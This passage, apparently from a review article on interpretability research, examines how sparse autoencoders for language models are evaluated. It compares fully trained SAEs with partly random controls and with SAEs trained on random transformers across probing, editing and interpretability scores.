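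Jørgensen and Hansen also found that SAEs with low and high L0 steered about equally well. They present this as a contrast with Wang and colleagues, but the two findings are compatible. Wang and colleagues found that interpretability was a better predictor of steering performance among sparse SAEs, which can be true even if sparse SAEs do not steer better. Jørgensen and Hansen wrote mainly in reply to AxBench. They did not rank SAEs by both interpretability and steering performance, so their study does not replicate the 90-SAE comparison. They could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs they tried.

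They also question the AxBench judge. When they steered with a latent for cavalry, the model brought a horse into an answer about a chicken, but the judge gave 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students tended to give higher scores than GPT-4o mini on some ratings, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

Other researchers are looking for properties that predict steering better than descriptions do. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) used only the decoder directions. The closeness of a latent's neighbours partly predicted the steering strength needed for a fixed effect, with absolute rank correlations of up to 0.55. On Qwen3 8B, the same measures helped to identify which latents could steer at all, but not which of those needed the least steering.

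## Autoencoders with random parts as a control

Studies often treat a high score as a sign that an SAE has learned real features. One way to check this is to score an SAE whose key parts are random. The random version should score much lower if high scores depend on learned features. If it scores about the same, the scores reflect something else, such as information already present in the activations or the number of latents.

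Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. Heap et al. instead trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, recommends a statistical test based on random networks. It describes correcting false or inflated results as "a low bar". For ordinary probes, the test eliminated some false discoveries and made effects substantially smaller.

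### Recovering 3,200 known features

Before using random controls, Korznikov and colleagues tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%.

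Each 100-dimensional vector combined about 20 features. The most common features appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. In another version, where all features were equally common, the JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs still explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features.

Korznikov and colleagues call this last version the simplest setting, but it is a hard one. A feature of strength 1 should register at 1 along its own direction, but the other active features add interference with a standard deviation of about

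√(20/100) ≈ 0.45

Even with the true directions, a simple encoder would give values above 1 to about 40 inactive features and to only about half of the 20 active ones. If 160 of 73,728 random directions were active in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the same kind of encoder would give values above 1 to about 5 inactive features and 80 active ones. The artificial data has the same ratio of features to dimensions but far fewer dimensions, so it may exaggerate how badly SAEs do on language models. It still proves that an SAE can reconstruct well while missing almost every feature.

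The ranking of designs is also uncertain. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on the artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, and TopK SAEs again recovered features best and Matryoshka SAEs worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on that data, but they used different training settings and a slightly different measure of recovery.

### Three partly random SAEs

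For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues built three controls:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions are random and never change, so training can adjust only the encoder.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights are random and never change, so training can adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: training can adjust everything, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

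The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from watching a JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, its explained variance was 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions were still close to their initial values. The researchers suspected that SAEs improve mainly through small adjustments to random directions, without discovering new ones.

They trained each version on 500 million tokens, using activations from two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. In the paper's summary, the controls scored close to the fully trained autoencoders on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with one latent (0.69 against 0.72), and editing facts in the RAVEL test (0.73 against 0.72). The best control had an explained variance of 0.79, against 0.85 with full training.

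No single control achieved all these scores. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

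The soft-frozen decoder matches full training on editing but not on probing. The frozen decoder comes closest to full training on probing but does much worse on editing. Taking the best of the three controls on each measure therefore makes random parts look more capable than any single control is.

Korznikov and colleagues also inspected latents by hand. From 200 random latents per SAE, they took the ones with the highest automated scores and read the passages that activated them. In the SAEs with a soft-frozen decoder or a frozen encoder, they found latents for future events and deadlines, for measurements and quantities, and for kindness and other good traits. Because they read only the top-scoring latents, this shows that partly random SAEs can have clear latents, but not how common they are. With the frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on the automated test, where guessing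 gives 0.5.

### The size of the gaps

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin's audit, gives the smallest reliable differences as 0.016 for automated interpretability, 0.035 for probing with one latent and 0.004 for editing (RAVEL). By these limits, full training's lead in interpretability is reliable, but its lead in probing could be noise. The soft-frozen decoder's lead in editing is also reliable.

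However, Chanin measured these limits on a different SAE, and the noise varied by up to a factor of two among the four SAEs in the audit. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 latents for interpretability, while Chanin scored 1,000. If the noise comes mainly from the choice of latents, the limit for 200 latents is about 0.036, slightly more than the gap of 0.03.

The variation between Korznikov and colleagues' own three seeds is a better guide. For editing, the standard deviation was 0.049 with full training and 0.038 with the soft-frozen decoder, so the 95% confidence interval for the soft-frozen decoder's lead is about −0.09 to 0.11. For probing, the interval for full training's lead over the frozen decoder is about −0.02 to 0.08. Both intervals are consistent with equal scores or a substantial difference.

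Across all layers and versions, the fully trained SAE did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Some of these comparisons involve weaker controls that the summary leaves out, but the claim that the controls "match" full training is still too strong.

The editing scores also need a baseline of about 0.5 rather than zero, because RAVEL averages cause and isolation, and an SAE that reconstructed perfectly and changed nothing would score about (0 + 1)/2. At layer 12, the fully trained SAE scored 0.22 above this baseline, the SAE with a frozen encoder 0.14 and the one with a frozen decoder only 0.05. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a similar score for a control there is not evidence that it can edit facts.

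### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds close to the random starting point, but it leaves a lot of freedom. Let r be the starting direction and t a feature's direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. Training can then choose

d = 0.8r + 0.6t

This direction has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It keeps the required similarity of 0.8 with r and has a similarity of 0.6 with t. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02, so the soft-frozen direction can be about 29 times as similar to its target as a random direction would typically be.

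Several such latents can do better together. If m of them share the target t but have perpendicular random parts, their sum has a similarity with t of

0.6 / √(0.36 + 0.64/m)

With four latents, this is 0.83. Since about 160 latents fire on each token, the SAE has room for such combinations.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE is very unlikely to align with real features. The calculation rules out a close match by a single latent, but it doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6, which is still far higher than expected between random directions.

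They also tried stricter limits, which show what happens as this freedom shrinks. The last row is for the frozen decoder, with its directions drawn uniformly at random from all possible directions.

| Required similarity to the start | Highest similarity to a perpendicular target | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
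| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing scores hardly change between 0.80 and 0.95. But even at 0.95, a direction still has enough freedom to be about 15 times closer to its target than chance. Without that freedom, the editing score drops to 0.56, which suggests that editing does depend on learned directions. Probing scores do not follow this trend.

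### What the trained half contributes

Probing scores do not depend directly on the decoder, because a probe uses only the latents' activation values. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent received another latent's direction. Chanin also tested an SAE whose weights were all random, with a firing threshold that gave it the same L0 as the trained SAE.

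| Measure | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling left the probing and automated interpretability scores unchanged, but it ruined the scores on the three measures that pass changed activations back through the decoder. Freezing the decoder should therefore do little harm in a probing test, since its random directions can affect the score only through the encoder, which is trained to fit them.

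In the version that scored 0.69 on probing with one latent, Korznikov and colleagues drew the random decoder directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, so they pointed more often along directions in which the activations vary most. When the directions were drawn uniformly instead, the score fell to 0.67 with one latent and from 0.80 to 0.77 with five.

The frozen encoder is a stricter control for probing, because training can change only the point at which its random latents start to fire. Its score of 0.73 with five latents is close to the 0.74 of Chanin's fully random SAE, although the two studies used different sets of tasks. Full training adds about 0.12 to either score. The random latents score this high because the language model's activations already contain the information needed for the task, a random latent picks up a little of it, and the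 probe uses the best latents out of tens of thousands.

On editing, by contrast, the frozen encoder scored 0.64, above the frozen decoder's 0.55. This may be because training can give each of the frozen encoder's latents a useful decoder direction, even though the latents fire in random patterns. The RAVEL test then trains a mask to choose which latents to copy.

Earlier work on image recognition also found that the learned directions matter less than researchers expected. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, replaced them with randomly chosen training examples without losing accuracy, and found that choosing a good encoder mattered more. But training examples contain information about the data, so this is also a weaker control than fully random directions.

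### SAEs on random transformers

Heap et al. wanted to know whether a high interpretability score shows that an SAE has found something the language model learned. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
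- the same, but with the trained vectors for input and output tokens left in place
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each input token's vector.

The noise version was a negative control. It gives the same word a different vector each time the word appears, so no latent can respond consistently to that word, and interpretability scores should be close to chance.

For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen latents and then took the fuzzing test. Scores were similar for the trained and random models and much lower for the noise control. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the trained and random models. The results held with the detection test, with ten times as much training data on two of the models, and with different SAE widths. Loss recovered could not be compared, because a random transformer predicts text badly with or without an SAE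 in place.

A random network can produce clear latents because it preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose an input x is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. If a random matrix W multiplies it, the result is

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the sparse list z stays the same, so an SAE could find latents for the same words in the output as in the input. This argument is exact only for a single matrix. Heap et al. also passed Gaussian noise through a small random network with a ReLU, and an SAE could represent the output almost as sparsely as it could the network's output for structured data. Random networks may therefore add sparse structure of their own. The experiments do not show which effect matters more.

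### Latents for single words

Heap et al. suspected that the random models' latents were simpler. To test this, they measured how a latent's activation is spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation in its top passages that falls on token t. The entropy is 0 for a latent that fires only on "papers" and 3 for one that fires equally on eight different tokens.

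In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, entropy was lower and did not rise in this way. The random models' sample latents fired on single words or word pieces, such as "trainers", "papers", "small" and "Stark". The explainer's descriptions of them could still be wrong. It described the "Stark" latent as responding to people or entities with authority over something, although the latent's top passages included Starkville, a city in Mississippi, and the fictional Tony Stark.

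Entropy also explains why the average scores were so similar. In the random models, latents that fired on many different tokens tended to have low interpretability scores, but the easy single-word latents raised the average. The trained model also had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, a difference that an average over all latents doesn't show.

Several replies in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* similarly argue that latents that fire on one word get high scores in any model because a judge can easily predict them. One reply mentions a latent that responds to a token's position in the text and argues that an SAE trained on a random transformer would not contain it, but the reply includes no search for such a latent.

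Another reply is that Bricken and colleagues had already run this kind of control in 2023, on a random version of their one-layer model. They also found many single-word latents, such as those for "span" and "file". Other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of words alone would produce. They judged this by eye on one small model, but the entropy results for much larger models support their conclusion.

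Heap et al. do not dispute this conclusion. They state that SAEs may capture more from trained transformers than from random ones, and that their result is only about what average scores can show. The paper's original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, was more provocative than the current one, which mentions only the metrics.

### What a control can rule out

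When a control matches the ordinary score, it rules out one explanation of that score. Which explanation it rules out depends on what training could still change:

| Control | What training still shapes | What a high score does not require, if the control matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The encoder and the language model | Learned decoder directions |
| Frozen encoder | The decoder, the thresholds and the language model | Learned firing patterns |
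| Soft-frozen decoder | The encoder, part of each decoder direction and the language model | Single decoder directions very close to the true features |
| Fully random SAE | The language model | Any SAE training |
| Random transformer | The SAE | A trained language model |

An ordinary SAE's latents may be correct even when the control scores equally well. Trained and random transformers both represent the word they have just read, so a latent for "papers" may be correct in both. Similarly, because an SAE with a frozen decoder can score well on probing, a good probing score doesn't establish that the decoder directions are right, though a fully trained SAE's directions might still be.

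Korznikov and colleagues changed their conclusion accordingly. The February 2026 version of their paper concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The later version presents the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. The controls support this later conclusion better than the earlier one, which relied mostly on the artificial data.

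Partly random TopK SAEs also scored close to fully trained ones on real activations, and Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage on artificial data does not carry over to language models. But if these scores don't measure whether an SAE has recovered the features, they can't support that inference either.

A clear gap between an SAE and the control shows that training contributed something to the score, but not that each latent corresponds to a feature of the model. An SAE whose "starts with S" latent fails to fire on "short" could still score far above the control. Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed could also both beat it, even though they share fewer than half of their latents.

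For new SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three controls on the same data, using several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap on each measure separately. Adding a fully random SAE like Chanin's would also show how much of the score comes from the activations alone.

Some measures do separate trained models from random ones. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Farnik and colleagues train pairs of SAEs, one on the input to part of a language model and one on its output. They penalise each pair for having many connections, where an output latent depends on an input latent. This made the connections sparser in both trained and random transformers, but the relative improvement was much larger in the trained ones. Ordinary SAEs also had slightly sparser connections on trained models. The sparsity of these connections therefore reflects some structure that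 the language model learned, unlike the average interpretability scores in Heap et al.
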